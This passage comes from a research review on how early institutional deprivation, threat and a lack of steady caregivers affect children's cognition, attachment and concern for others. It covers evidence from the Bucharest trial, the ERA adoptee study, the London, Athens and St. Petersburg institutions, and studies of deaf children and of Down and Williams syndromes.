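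Two analyses of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, an American project, came to different conclusions. *Rethinking cardiac neurodevelopment* describes the first, by Russell and colleagues, which used data on nearly 12,000 children. They treated poverty and troubled caregivers as deprivation, and family conflict as threat. Deprivation better predicted cognitive decline, while threat better predicted worsening mental health. This fits the model, but poverty is a poor measure of missing care.

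In *Cognitive and affective neurodevelopment in youth exposed to deprivation and threat*, Kardan, Angstadt and colleagues (2026) matched exposed children with unexposed ones on family income and parents' education. Deprived children and children exposed to threat had similar delays in brain development and cognitive performance. Neither group differed detectably from its matches in brain responses to rewards or fearful faces, although the model suggests that threat would affect these responses. However, about half of the threat group had also been deprived, which could explain the group's cognitive delay.

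The clearest recent support comes from *Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control* (Sætren, Tjora and colleagues, 2026), which followed 902 adolescents in Norway from about age 13 to 15. In an online task, they pressed a key for one facial expression and had to hold back for another. On average, they wrongly pressed for angry faces 4.6 times out of 10 at age 13 and 3.3 times out of 10 at age 15. Those who had reported more violence or abuse improved less. Neglect did not predict less improvement, although the researchers had expected it to. Neither kind of adversity made a difference with neutral faces.

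The effect of threat was small (a standardized coefficient of 0.09), and only 574 of the adolescents did the task both times. Still, the result illustrates how threat could affect conduct without affecting values. A teenager who finds it hard to hold back when faced with anger will probably get into more fights, whatever they feel about the other person afterwards.

None of these studies measured what the participants would give up for someone else. Most of the participants had also grown up in families, where neglect is usually much milder than in an institution.

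### Stress in the Bucharest trial

BEIP avoids some of these problems because the researchers assigned care at random. When the children were nearing adolescence, the researchers gave them stressful tasks in a laboratory. Wade and colleagues report that children in the usual-care group had weak cortisol and sympathetic responses. Children in the foster-care group, especially those who had joined a family before age two, responded much like children who had never lived in an institution.

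Because the trial assigned children to foster care at random, the weak stress responses must be at least partly an effect of staying in the institution. In this trial, a disturbed stress system is therefore a result of the children's care and can't be treated as a separate, competing explanation. But foster care may have removed threats as well as added comfort, and the trial can't separate these effects.

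Wade and colleagues found that stressful events at 12 predicted worse behaviour at 16 only in the usual-care group. They studied 48 children from that group, 50 from the foster-care group and 44 who had always lived with their families. They adjusted for sex and for behaviour problems at 12, and separated events a child might have helped to cause, such as trouble with the law, from events outside the child's control, such as a death in the family.

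Only the uncontrollable events predicted later problems. Each such event was associated with an increase in problems of about 0.32 standard deviations in the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.54) and 0.05 in the foster-care group (−0.10 to 0.20). This pattern is hard to explain by the children's own behaviour, because difficult behaviour can lead to some stressful events but does not usually cause events such as a death in the family.

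A significant result in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Calculated from the published intervals, the p-value for the difference between the groups is about 0.04 for uncontrollable events and about 0.12 for all events together. This is moderate evidence of a difference. A separate analysis adds some support, because in it uncontrollable events predicted more problems the longer a child had spent in institutions.

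If the usual-care children had never learned to care about others, one might expect them to behave worse whether or not anything bad had happened to them recently. A difference that grows with stress fits poor stress regulation better. It does not rule out that they never learned to care, because concern for others may be what stops people from lashing out under stress.

### Learning from rewards and patterns

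Missing care might also cause social problems by impairing associative learning, which is learning what goes together, such as an action and its reward. Sheridan and colleagues gave the Bucharest children two tasks at age 12. In the first, a correct response earned between zero and four stars, depending on the trial. Children usually do better when more stars are at stake. The 42 children in the usual-care group improved less as the stakes rose than the 48 in the foster-care group, who did as well as children raised in their own families.

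In the second task, the children pressed keys to match numbers on a screen. In some rounds the numbers followed a pattern, and a child who learned it, even without realising, would make fewer mistakes. The usual-care group again gained less than the foster-care group. Because the children were randomly assigned to the groups, both results are good evidence that early care affects learning.

The connection with social problems is weaker. Learning of the number pattern statistically accounted for part of the relation between foster care and teachers' ratings of how well the children got on with peers. But foster care had no overall effect on those ratings (p = 0.93), and both groups from institutions had worse peer relationships than the family-reared children. A mediation analysis can still find an indirect effect if foster care helped peer relationships by improving learning but harmed them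 in some other way, or if the trial was too small to detect a modest overall benefit. Caregivers' ratings showed the same indirect effect only after adjustment for depression. The trial did not randomize learning itself, so these results also depend on the usual assumptions of mediation analysis.

Sheridan and colleagues suggest that babies learn to make associations partly because caregivers respond predictably to them. If so, the children in institutions lacked these predictable responses, which normally come from people but are not lessons about caring. A child who is slow to notice patterns may misread the rhythm of a game or a conversation and end up with few friends, despite caring about other children as much as anyone does. The same weakness could also make it harder to learn that certain actions upset people, in which case the child's values might suffer even with plenty of adults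 to teach them.

### Two routes to callous-unemotional traits

Psychologists have proposed two routes to callous-unemotional traits, and a failure to teach the child to care is not the cause in either. In the primary variant, a child responds weakly to emotion from the start, largely for genetic reasons. *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* describes a related theory, in which low fear makes it hard for a child to learn from other people's distress or anger that an action was harmful.

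Children with the secondary variant have strong emotions and learn to shut them off after abuse, neglect or violence. Pasalich and colleagues explain that this numbness may protect a child in the short term but later gets in the way of close relationships. They cite evidence that numbing helps account for the link between callous-unemotional traits and mistreatment by someone close.

Researchers usually tell the variants apart by anxiety. A person who barely reacts to danger should seldom be anxious, whereas someone who is suppressing strong feelings will probably still be anxious. Sorting children by their history of maltreatment would be circular, since the secondary group would then have suffered more maltreatment by definition.

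*Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* (Gao, Guariguata and Kofler, 2025) applied this method to 340 children aged 8 to 10 in Brooklyn. Gao and colleagues took the top and bottom thirds on callous-unemotional traits and split each at the median for anxiety to form four groups. The anxious children with high traits had faced more adversity and had more behaviour problems. They also had a distinctive bodily response while trying to show or hide emotions during film clips. Gao and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a study of young offenders, in which 82 per cent of violent incidents in the anxious group were angry reactions to a perceived provocation, compared with 54 per cent in the group with low anxiety.

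A median split always produces an anxious group, whether or not two distinct types exist. Adversity also makes many children anxious, so anxious children with high traits would tend to have harder histories even if there were only one route to those traits. Findings on neglect are inconsistent. Gao and colleagues mention one study of incarcerated boys in which the low-anxiety group had suffered more emotional and physical neglect, and another study in which physical neglect was more common in the anxious group. Researchers are still testing how to distinguish the subtypes, as the study protocol *Validation of the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE)* shows.

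The scheme also has no obvious place for a child who never learned to care because nobody cared for them, and who was not born unresponsive or numbed by trauma. Such a child might well be calm, and researchers would then put them in the low-anxiety group and suspect a genetic cause. High anxiety among callous adoptees from institutions would therefore favour numbing over a failure to learn to care, while low anxiety could reflect either that failure or inherited temperament. Random assignment to foster care could help to decide between those two, because it balances inherited temperament across the groups. If foster care reduced callousness among children with little anxiety, temperament alone could not explain the difference.

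## Separating cognitive delay and disability from missing care

Besides an inherited temperament, some children bring a disability into an institution, such as brain damage from a mother's heavy drinking. Others arrive healthy and fall behind because nobody talks to them or plays with them. A child may reach a normal IQ but remain poor at theory of mind. Any of these children might seem not to care about other people.

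A disability from birth would confound the link between missing care and the outcome, while delay caused by neglect would mediate it. In the second case, missing care would be responsible for the outcome, but this would not show that care teaches a child to value other people. Poor theory of mind in a child of normal intelligence would be a more specific effect of missing social input, though it would still be a difference in ability rather than in what the child wants.

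Researchers can begin to separate disability from delay by following children after adoption, since a genetic syndrome does not disappear in a good home. When the ERA children arrived in Britain, their average developmental quotient was 63 (100 is normal for a child's age). By age four it was close to normal, so most of their early delay must have come from the conditions they had lived in. The researchers obtained the arrival scores retrospectively, so the recovery may look larger than it was. The average also reveals little about the minority who did not catch up, which probably includes most of the children with disabilities from birth.

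### Who entered institutions and who left them

Most of the ERA children entered an institution soon after birth, at an average age of about ten days. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, argue that parents are very unlikely to have given up babies because they seemed autistic, since the signs are extremely hard to spot so early. *Do natural experiments have an important future* adds that virtually no children left the institutions before the government fell in 1989, so the healthiest had not already left. It concludes that the ERA study essentially removed selection bias.

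Some children may have been harmed before they entered an institution. A woman who drinks heavily may harm her baby before birth and also be unable to keep it, even if the newborn looks healthy. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports that 33 per cent of the Romanian adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution weighed under 2,500 grams at birth, compared with 22 per cent of those with a shorter stay and 12 per cent of the British adoptees. The difference between the two Romanian groups could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the long-stay group and the British adoptees probably is not.

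The short-stay group of 67 also includes 21 children who came to Britain directly from their own homes. Comparing short stays with long ones therefore partly means comparing children whose parents had kept them with children whose parents had not.

British parents also chose among the children they saw, which could have biased the results in either direction. Disabilities are easier to notice in a toddler than in a newborn. If parents avoided children with obvious problems, the older adoptees would have been unusually healthy, and the study would understate the harm of a long stay. If some parents instead chose the toddlers who seemed most in need, the study would overstate it.

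Medical screening can miss biological causes of delay. The Bucharest researchers excluded children with genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome, but prenatal alcohol exposure can damage the brain without changing the face, and a mild learning disability may not be apparent in a one-year-old. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues excluded two of 28 ERA children with marked autistic features because of specific biological risks such as fetal alcohol syndrome, but others may have had similar risks that nobody identified.

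### Deprivation-specific patterns

Rutter and colleagues used the term "deprivation-specific patterns" for the four problems most strongly linked to the institutions. Two of them, disinhibited attachment and quasi-autism (behaviour resembling autism), are rare in children without a history of institutional deprivation. Inattention and low IQ have many other causes, so they are stronger evidence of deprivation when they occur with one of the rarer problems.

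The table gives the percentage of ERA children with each problem at age six. The last column shows how strongly each problem was associated with cognitive impairment among the Romanian adoptees.

| Problem at age six | Romanian adoptees | British adoptees | Correlation with cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention and overactivity | 25.3% | 9.6% | 0.26 |
| Disinhibited attachment | 20.7% | 3.8% | 0.20 |
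| Cognitive impairment | 14.0% | 2.0% | – |
| Quasi-autism | 12.1% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Peer difficulties | 18.9% | 9.6% | 0.47 |
| Conduct problems | 8.0% | 9.6% | 0.03 |
| Emotional difficulties | 3.7% | 9.6% | 0.05 |

The top four problems were significantly more common in the Romanian group, and even more common among children who had left Romania later. The other three were not. General damage might be expected to raise the rate of every problem, so this pattern counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

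Of these outcomes, conduct problems are the most relevant to values. The questionnaires asked whether the child bullied others, told lies or was inconsiderate. At six, the Romanian adoptees had no more conduct problems than the British ones, and those with cognitive impairment had no more than the rest. If low ability by itself made children treat others badly, the impaired children should have had more. But only about 13 Romanian adoptees had conduct problems, so the correlation of 0.03 with cognitive impairment is imprecise. Rutter and colleagues also found that conduct problems had clearly increased by age 11. The increase was most strongly associated with inattention and overactivity, which suggests poor self-control at least as much as a lack of concern for others.

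Quasi-autism is the most surprising of the patterns, because ordinary autism is strongly genetic and there is little evidence that upbringing causes it. The first report, *Quasi-autistic patterns following severe early global privation* (1999), found it in 6 per cent of 111 Romanian adoptees and milder features in another 6 per cent. The children looked much like other autistic children at four but had improved by six. *Controversies in autism* describes a Dutch study in which 13 of 80 Romanian adoptees scored in the autistic range, so the pattern is not limited to the British families or researchers.

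As the ERA study continued, the number of children with quasi-autism rose to 28, all of whom had spent more than six months in deprivation. If the condition were unrelated to length of stay, there would be less than a one-in-a-million chance that none of the 64 Romanian adoptees who left earlier would have it. A disability present from birth and unrelated to length of stay therefore cannot explain why all the cases were among children who stayed longer.

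Deprivation cannot be the whole explanation either. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues compared 26 of these children with 75 adoptees who had also spent more than six months in deprivation but did not have quasi-autism. The two groups had spent almost the same time in institutions, 18.5 and 19.3 months on average. Something else must have made some children more susceptible, perhaps their genes, their health at birth or how the staff treated them. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) point out that the long-stay adoptees without quasi-autism also had raised autism symptoms, though below the threshold. Quasi-autism may therefore be the severe end of an effect that most of the long-stay children experienced to some degree.

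The early improvement did not continue for most of the children. In their early twenties, 59 per cent of the quasi-autistic group were unemployed, compared with 26 per cent of the equally deprived group without quasi-autism, and 44 per cent were registered disabled, against 6 per cent. Disinhibited behaviour faded in more of the children. Gorter and colleagues note that 54 per cent of the ERA children who showed it at six still did at 11, and 33 per cent did at 15. But most of the long-stay adoptees who showed it at 15 still did as adults.

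Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found that the long-stay group had a much higher rate of IQs below 80 at ages 6 and 11. By ages 22 to 25 that rate was normal, but symptoms of autism, disinhibition and inattention remained well above normal. Low IQ alone therefore cannot explain the continuing social problems of adults whose IQ has recovered.

But the recovery was incomplete. A person whose IQ rises from 78 to 84 no longer counts as impaired but is still well below average, and the long-stay adoptees' average IQ remained lower than the other adoptees'. Early delay can also have effects that outlast it. A child who could not follow other children's conversations at five may have had few friends at ten, and so less practice at friendship by the time their language caught up.

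The findings on quasi-autism give little reason to equate it with indifference to people. *What Is Distinctive About Autism Arising Following Severe Institutional Deprivation?* (Rodriguez-Perez, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) compared the quasi-autistic group with autistic children who had not lived in institutions. The groups were similar overall, but in the deprived group the difficulties with social give-and-take were milder and declined over time, while oddities of speech persisted. In the 2023 study, the quasi-autistic adults described relationships with their parents that were as good as other adoptees'. Their parents reported more conduct problems than parents in the low-deprivation group did, but the average score was still just within the questionnaire's normal range. These findings don't measure concern for others directly, but they do suggest that people can have serious difficulty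 dealing with others and still be attached to them.

### Theory of mind, executive function and language

The ERA researchers also tested whether weaknesses in particular abilities explained the children's problems. *Do Theory of Mind and Executive Function Deficits Underlie the Adverse Outcomes* (Colvert, Rutter and colleagues, 2008) reports two tests the children took at age 11. In the Strange Stories, a character says something that is not literally true, such as a joke or a white lie, and the child explains why. The Stroop task measures executive function, the ability to control one's attention and impulses, by asking the child to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The Romanian adoptees did worse than the British ones on both tests, especially if they had spent more than six months in an institution.

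Poor scores on the tests of theory of mind and executive function statistically accounted for part of the link between deprivation and quasi-autism. Executive function may also have accounted for part of the link with inattention. Neither ability seemed to explain disinhibited attachment, so a failure to understand other people's minds is probably not why some children went off with strangers. Colvert and colleagues conclude that the two abilities do not account for the overall pattern of difficulties.

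The quasi-autism result is of limited value because difficulty in understanding what people mean is almost part of the definition of autism, so a test of that difficulty will almost inevitably appear to explain it. The researchers also gave the tests at age 11, years after many of the children had first shown autistic behaviour, and avoiding conversation may itself make a child worse at theory of mind. The most important limitation for the question of values is that the study did not test whether either ability explained callous-unemotional traits.

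Language could affect all of these results, since a child with a small vocabulary may understand a white lie but be unable to explain it. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* (Humphreys, Machlin and colleagues, 2020) tested the Bucharest participants' understanding of words at age 18. The average score was 86.9 for the 89 who had lived in institutions and 105.4 for the 40 who had always lived with their families.

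Disabilities that the original screening missed are unlikely to explain a difference of 18.5 points. If an undetected disability lowered a child's score by 30 points, about 62 per cent of the institutional group and none of the comparison group would need to have one to produce the whole difference. Family background is harder to exclude, because inherited differences or the effects of poverty in pregnancy could lower every child's score by a few points.

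The randomized comparison avoids that problem but is less precise. Children assigned to foster care averaged 89.3 and those assigned to care as usual averaged 84.3, a difference that was not significant. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 13 from foster care. As with growth, the usual-care children's later moves to families may have hidden part of the benefit. Humphreys and colleagues also found that participants who spent more of their childhood in institutions had lower scores, but length of stay was not randomly assigned, and families may have been more willing to take children who talked well.

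The same paper also followed 3,342 American children living with their families. Those who had received less play, reading and responsive attention by age three understood fewer words at age nine, even after adjustment for family income and the mother's education. Food shortages and institutional life cannot explain this result, but parents who talk and read less may also pass on genes that affect language.

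Language predicted helping among the toddlers in Simferopol, so a lasting language deficit might make deprived people look less caring than they are. The Bucharest trial suggests that executive function also matters. *Global deficits in executive functioning are transdiagnostic mediators* describes broad weaknesses in executive function as one way severe neglect leads to many kinds of psychiatric problems in adolescence.

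### Deaf children of hearing parents

Many deaf children have lacked conversation while getting enough food and affection, unlike children in institutions, who lacked almost everything else too. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and many of those parents never learn to sign fluently, so the family may use gestures for practical matters but rarely discuss what anyone thinks or feels.

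*Deafness, conversation and theory of mind* (Peterson and Siegal, 1995) describes a standard test given to 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13. A doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, another doll moves the marble, and the child says where the first doll will look for it. Most hearing children pass by about age five. Seventeen of the deaf children failed, although their general intelligence was normal.

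Deafness itself does not cause the delay in theory of mind. Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents were behind. The delay also appeared on tasks that required very little language, so the children had not simply misunderstood the questions.

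This is much better evidence for a specific social cause than anything from the studies of institutions. A shortage of conversation can delay theory of mind by years in a well-fed child with a family and a normal IQ. The ERA children's poor scores on the Strange Stories could therefore have the same cause, without general brain damage.

There is less evidence on what deaf children care about, and it is harder to interpret. In *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents* (2015), Netten and colleagues compared 122 deaf or hard-of-hearing children with 162 hearing children of about age 12. The deaf and hard-of-hearing children reported less understanding of others' feelings and less motivation to help. When the researchers staged an upsetting event, these children paid more attention to it than the hearing children did but gave less support. Their attention suggests that they were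 not indifferent. They may not have known what to say, or may have expected a hearing adult not to understand them.

But their lower motivation to help could also be real, and then conversation might contribute to values as well as to theory of mind. Adults often explain to a child why someone is crying or why a broken promise matters, and a child who cannot follow such talk misses much moral teaching. The study cannot establish whether conversation has this effect, because some causes of deafness, such as meningitis and premature birth, can also damage the brain, and failed communication may strain a child's relationship with their parents. Studies of moral judgment that vary intention and harm separately would help, since deaf children with delayed theory of mind might condemn accidents harshly, as the boys in Cali did, while caring about harm as much as other children.

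### Low ability with concern, and callousness without low ability

If cognitive delay explained deprived children's lack of concern, other people with low IQs should lack concern too. People with Down syndrome usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. Kasari, Freeman and Bass (2003), in *Empathy and response to distress in children with Down syndrome*, had an adult pretend to be hurt or upset. The children with Down syndrome looked at the adult more and offered more comfort than the comparison children. They did less well when the researchers asked how they would feel in a story character's place. A researcher who used only the stories might have concluded that they lacked empathy.

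Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of about 25 genes, shows that concern for others can be separate from both theory of mind and IQ. In *A componential view of theory of mind*, Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (2000) found that children with the syndrome were no better than other children with learning disabilities at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. But in related work, when an adult pretended to have hurt her knee, children with Williams syndrome showed more concern than children with a different genetic syndrome.

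People with Williams syndrome tend to approach strangers eagerly, much as some adoptees from institutions do. They have usually grown up with attentive parents, so this behaviour can have a cause other than missing care. It need not be genetic in the adoptees, though, because it was more common among those who had spent longer in institutions.

Many people have normal intelligence but little concern for others. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection*, pooled studies of psychopathic and similar traits and found almost no relation to general mental ability. Among the long-stay ERA adoptees, adults with disinhibited engagement had much higher callousness scores than those without it, but their average IQ was only about five points lower (91 versus 96), a difference that could be due to chance.

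These cases show that a low IQ is not enough to make someone uncaring and that people with a normal IQ can be uncaring too. They also show that each point of IQ does not add the same amount of concern, because people with Down syndrome would then be among the least caring people. IQ alone therefore cannot fully explain deprived children's callousness.

Cognitive delay may still have played a part. Low ability might reduce concern only in combination with neglect, for example because a slow child needs more patient teaching about other people and the institution provides less. Nearly all the children in the studies of Down and Williams syndromes had families to teach them. The syndromes also affect the brain in particular ways, and Williams syndrome seems to increase interest in people directly, so these children do not show what a general delay does. The experiments also did not test whether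 the children would give up something they wanted.

### Understanding and feeling in maltreated adults

A more direct test measures ability and feeling in the same people and compares how well each explains their behavior. Benoit and colleagues did this in an online study. Feeling statistically accounted for the two decisions in which maltreated people behaved worse, but understanding did not. When the researchers tested different kinds of understanding one at a time, however, several appeared to link maltreatment with taking another player's points.

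On the scale closest to theory of mind, participants reported how well they understood other people. Their scores were only weakly correlated with maltreatment (−0.15) and not significantly related to either decision. Sharing others' emotions correlated −0.62 with maltreatment and 0.54 with leaving the other player's points alone. If these adults had behaved worse mainly because they couldn't read minds, the scale for understanding others should have been more strongly related to maltreatment and to the decisions.

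But the participants rated their own understanding of others, and people who misread others often do not realise it. A test such as the Strange Stories might have shown a stronger relation. Benoit and colleagues also discarded decisions in games whose rules a participant had not understood. This was sensible, but it probably removed some of the least able participants, which would make ability look less important than it is.

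The design also leaves the direction of cause open. Participants recalled their childhoods as adults, and someone who is currently hostile or depressed may remember more mistreatment. Participants may also have described themselves as unfeeling partly because they knew how they treated others. The researchers also combined abuse and neglect into one score and did not adjust for mental illness. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that uncaring behaviour in maltreated adults is not just a failure of understanding, but it is weak evidence on whether missing care, as opposed to abuse, reduced their concern for others.

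## Comparing institutions that met physical needs but gave no steady caregiver

At the second and third of Gunnar's levels of deprivation, children had enough food and medical care but no lasting relationship with any adult, so hunger and untreated illness are unlikely causes of their later trouble with other people. At the second level, they also had too little conversation and play. Comparing the two levels may therefore help separate the effect of a steady caregiver from the effect of stimulation.

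### Nurseries in London and Athens

The British psychologist Barbara Tizard found something close to the third level in London's residential nurseries in the late 1960s. The nurseries had plenty of staff, toys and books, and the staff talked to the children a good deal, but managers discouraged nurses from becoming close to any one child. Simply Psychology's *Hodges and Tizard (1989)*, a summary for students, describes the sample as 65 children who had entered care before six months of age. On average, 24 people had looked after each child for at least a week by the age of two, and about 50 had by four and a half.

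At that age, 24 of the children were living with adoptive parents, 15 had returned to a birth parent, and 26 were still in a nursery. The nursery children had a normal average IQ of about 105, so losing one caregiver after another had not caused any general cognitive delay. But staff said that 18 of the 26 did not care deeply about anyone. The staff were describing attachment to a particular person, not the children's values, and the children had no such person because no caregiver stayed.

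For *Social and family relationships of ex-institutional adolescents* (1989), Jill Hodges and Tizard traced about 40 of the children at 16. Most of the adopted children were close to their adoptive mothers, but only about half of the "restored" children, who had returned to a birth parent, were close to their mothers. Both groups had spent their first years in the same nurseries, so the nurseries cannot explain this difference. The adoptive parents had very much wanted a child and were usually better off, while some of the birth parents had mixed feelings about taking theirs back. An early lack of steady care evidently did not prevent a close attachment later.

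Outside the family, adopted and restored adolescents had similar difficulties. They were less likely than classmates to have a special friend, sought more attention from adults, and tended to be friendly with anyone who was friendly to them. Teachers also described them as more quarrelsome and more likely to bully. Since the two groups had grown up in different homes, these problems more likely came from something they shared. That could be the nurseries, but they also shared the kind of family background that leads parents to give up a baby.

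*Does the type of care matter* describes a later British study that compared 19 primary school children who had lived in institutions since before their first birthday with 19 children who had lived with one foster family since that age and had comparable biological backgrounds. Teachers and observers found much more inattention and overactivity in the institutional group, and cognitive deficits did not explain the difference. About a third of the institutional group, but none of the fostered children, were both inattentive and markedly unselective in their relationships. The small groups make these proportions imprecise, but because the children's backgrounds were comparable, inherited problems are a less convincing explanation here than in Tizard's study.

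Bullying comes closest to measuring values of all the outcomes in these studies, but it is ambiguous. An inattentive, impulsive teenager may get into quarrels without wishing anyone harm, and a teenager who has never had to keep a friend may not have learned how.

Metera, the centre in Athens, gave its babies much less play and conversation than the London nurseries did. In *Early experiences and attachment relationships of Greek infants raised in residential group care*, Panayiota Vorria and colleagues (2003) compared 86 babies there with 41 who lived with both parents and attended day care full time. About 66 per cent of the Metera babies showed disorganized attachment, meaning contradictory or fearful behaviour towards the caregiver when reunited, compared with 25 per cent of the day-care babies. The day-care babies also spent their days in a group with several adults, but they went home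 to their parents every evening, so daytime group care alone is not enough to explain the result.

The Metera babies were also behind in cognitive development. When Vorria's team saw them again at four, about two years after adoption, they still scored lower on cognitive tests and were worse at understanding other people's feelings. The London children, who had just as little continuity but much more conversation, had normal IQs. This suggests that intelligence depends more on how much adults talk and play with a child than on whether those adults stay the same. The conclusion is only tentative because the two groups also differed in country, decade, age and tests.

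### Daily life in the St. Petersburg baby homes

The most detailed evidence comes from three state "baby homes" in St. Petersburg for children up to age four. In *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*, Groark, McCall and colleagues judged the food, medical care, hygiene, safety, toys and number of staff adequate by American standards. However, many of the toys sat on shelves out of the children's reach.

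A child in these homes could meet 60 to 100 caregivers in two years. In a typical week, nine caregivers plus substitutes looked after each group of 12 to 14 children, often in shifts of up to 24 hours followed by days off. A child would probably not see the same caregiver two days in a row. Caregivers had about two months' holiday a year, and 30 per cent of them left each year. The homes also moved children to a new group with new staff at around 3, 9, 12 and 24 months.

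One member of the research team, Rifkat Muhamedrahimov, timed what the caregivers did over three hours. They spent only 2.3 minutes responding to something an infant under three months old did, and 1.1 minutes for an infant between three and ten months. They spent 17 to 19 minutes on interactions they started themselves, and less than 13 minutes talking to the children. They left crying unanswered for 10 to 12 minutes. They fed the children in silence, which took between 4.5 and 11.5 minutes.

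The caregivers stayed emotionally distant because they wanted to spare themselves the pain of parting and believed that a child used to affection would cope badly in the harsher orphanages that came next. Among the older children, aggression was common and often got them what they wanted. Staff usually stopped it when they saw it, but did not always tell the aggressor off. These children lacked moral instruction as well as affection, so a study that found them callous could not have shown which lack was responsible.

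### Changing two of the three homes

In the early 2000s the researchers changed the care in two of the homes. In one, they trained the staff to be warmer, respond to what a child did, and let the child lead in play. The training took 25 working days, and supervisors then watched each caregiver and gave advice. A second home received the same training and also reorganized its groups and shifts. The third continued its usual care.

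The reorganization split each group in two and gave each half a pair of primary caregivers, at least one of whom was there every day. Children no longer moved to new groups as they got older. For an hour every morning and every afternoon, the primary caregivers played with the children in their group without visitors. In *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience*, Hawk, McCall and colleagues (2018) used employment records to check how much the children's experience had changed.

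| | No change | Training only | Training and reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregivers a child saw per month | 10–12 | 10–12 | About 6 |
| Caregivers over 19 months or more | 60–100 | 60–100 | About 30 |
| Days in a row a caregiver worked | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 (primary caregivers) |
| Children in a group | 12–14 | 12–14 | About 6 |

The team published its main results in a 2008 monograph. According to Hawk and colleagues' summary, children in the reorganized home did better than those in the other two on every developmental scale, and they improved more the longer they had lived with the changes. There were few differences between the home with training only and the home with no change.

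That gradient is more convincing than most. McCall notes that as many as half the children in these institutions may leave in a year. If adoptive parents take the healthiest first, the children who stay longest should look worse, but in the reorganized home they looked better.

Groark and colleagues give early figures for that home, comparing children's scores with predictions of how each child would have developed without the changes. The predictions used the child's first score and the pattern of scores by age before the project began. Children without disabilities scored 19 per cent above prediction in cognition and 14 per cent above prediction in social skills. Severely disabled children, whom the staff had previously neglected most, scored 52 per cent above prediction in social skills. The caregivers became less anxious, although many had feared that the changes would mean more work.

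Hawk and colleagues later reanalysed the data for 285 children without serious disabilities, following each child through roughly the first year in the home. The next table gives the monthly gain of infants who had come straight from hospital, compared with infants in the unchanged home. Fifteen points is one standard deviation.

| Extra gain per month | Training only | Training and reorganization |
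|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills | +3.3 | +5.3 |
| Communication | +2.5 | +4.4 |
| Cognition | +3.2 | +1.9 |

In the unchanged home, the infants' social scores fell by 2.2 points a month and their communication scores by 2.7, because they were learning more slowly than other children their age. Training alone prevented those declines. Cognition improved about equally in the two changed homes (the difference between 3.2 and 1.9 could be due to chance), but social skills improved significantly faster in the reorganized one. Hawk and colleagues conclude that a caregiver's sensitivity matters more for cognition, while having the same caregivers matters more for social and emotional development.

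### How far the design separates the causes

The researchers assigned whole homes, rather than individual children, to the three conditions. There was only one home in each, so the effects of a treatment can't be separated from the effects of anything else peculiar to that home. Two members of the research team worked at the home that received both changes, while the director of the unchanged home thought her traditional methods were better for children. Groark and colleagues mention her confidence as a safeguard, since staff who believe in their methods should not be demoralized by missing out. But it means the homes differed in leadership as well as treatment.

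Comparing each home with its own past helps rule out lasting differences between the homes, such as a better director, as the cause of the improvement, because they would already have affected the scores before the project began. Another explanation would require something else to have changed in the reorganized home at about the same time.

In Hawk and colleagues' analysis, infants in both changed homes had social scores roughly 15 points lower than those in the unchanged home about two months after arrival. Some of their later gain may just be recovery from unusually low first scores. At 5.3 points a month, infants in the reorganized home would have caught up within three months and been about 17 points ahead after six, which recovery alone would not produce. Infants in the home that received only training would have been about 5 points ahead after six months, so the evidence that training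 alone helped them socially is much weaker.

The comparison also does not fully separate sensitivity from consistency. Caregivers in the reorganized home scored higher for how well they treated and stimulated the children than caregivers who received only training. The reorganization may have helped them apply their training, since responding to six children is easier than responding to 13. The faster social progress in that home could therefore come from more sensitive care, more consistent care or smaller groups.

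Stimulation is another possible explanation. The reorganized home removed its large group playpens and bought more toys, rugs to play on and furniture. On the caregiving scale, its scores rose by only 7 per cent for responsiveness, but by 19 per cent for learning materials and 70 per cent for variety. The children's surroundings therefore changed along with their relationships. These percentages are not evidence that toys mattered more than warmth, because they depend on how each part of the scale counts its items.

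In *Caregiver–child interaction, caregiver transitions, and group size as mediators*, Warner analysed data on 163 of the children to test which of the changes accounted for the benefits to attachment and growth. Because one home made the changes together, their effects can be only partly separated statistically, and the analysis depends on the usual assumptions of mediation analysis. A better test would vary only the stability of caregivers. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues describe some SOS Children's Villages, run by an international charity, where the same caregiver lives around the clock with six to eight children. Researchers could compare these houses with others of the same size and equally well equipped, where equally warm staff work in rotating shifts.

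### After the children joined families

American families had adopted many children from these homes before the project began. According to Groark and colleagues, most of them were doing as well as other American children or better. But among those over three, serious problems with hyperactivity, self-control or social responsibility were more common than usual, especially in those adopted after their first birthday. Good food and medical care had not prevented these problems, though the adoptive parents supplied the ratings, and some of the children may have been exposed to alcohol before birth.

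*Development of children adopted to the United States following a social–emotional intervention* (2019) compares 220 adoptees who had received usual care with 94 from the training-only condition and 45 who had experienced both changes. Up to six and a half years after adoption, the children who had received better care were more securely attached and less indiscriminately friendly, and they had fewer behaviour problems. The differences were small, and all the groups were generally in the normal range. In *The Development of Children Adopted Following a Social-Emotional Intervention in an Institution* (Julian, 2015), an earlier dissertation on the same adoptees, only the children from the reorganized home were less friendly towards strangers.

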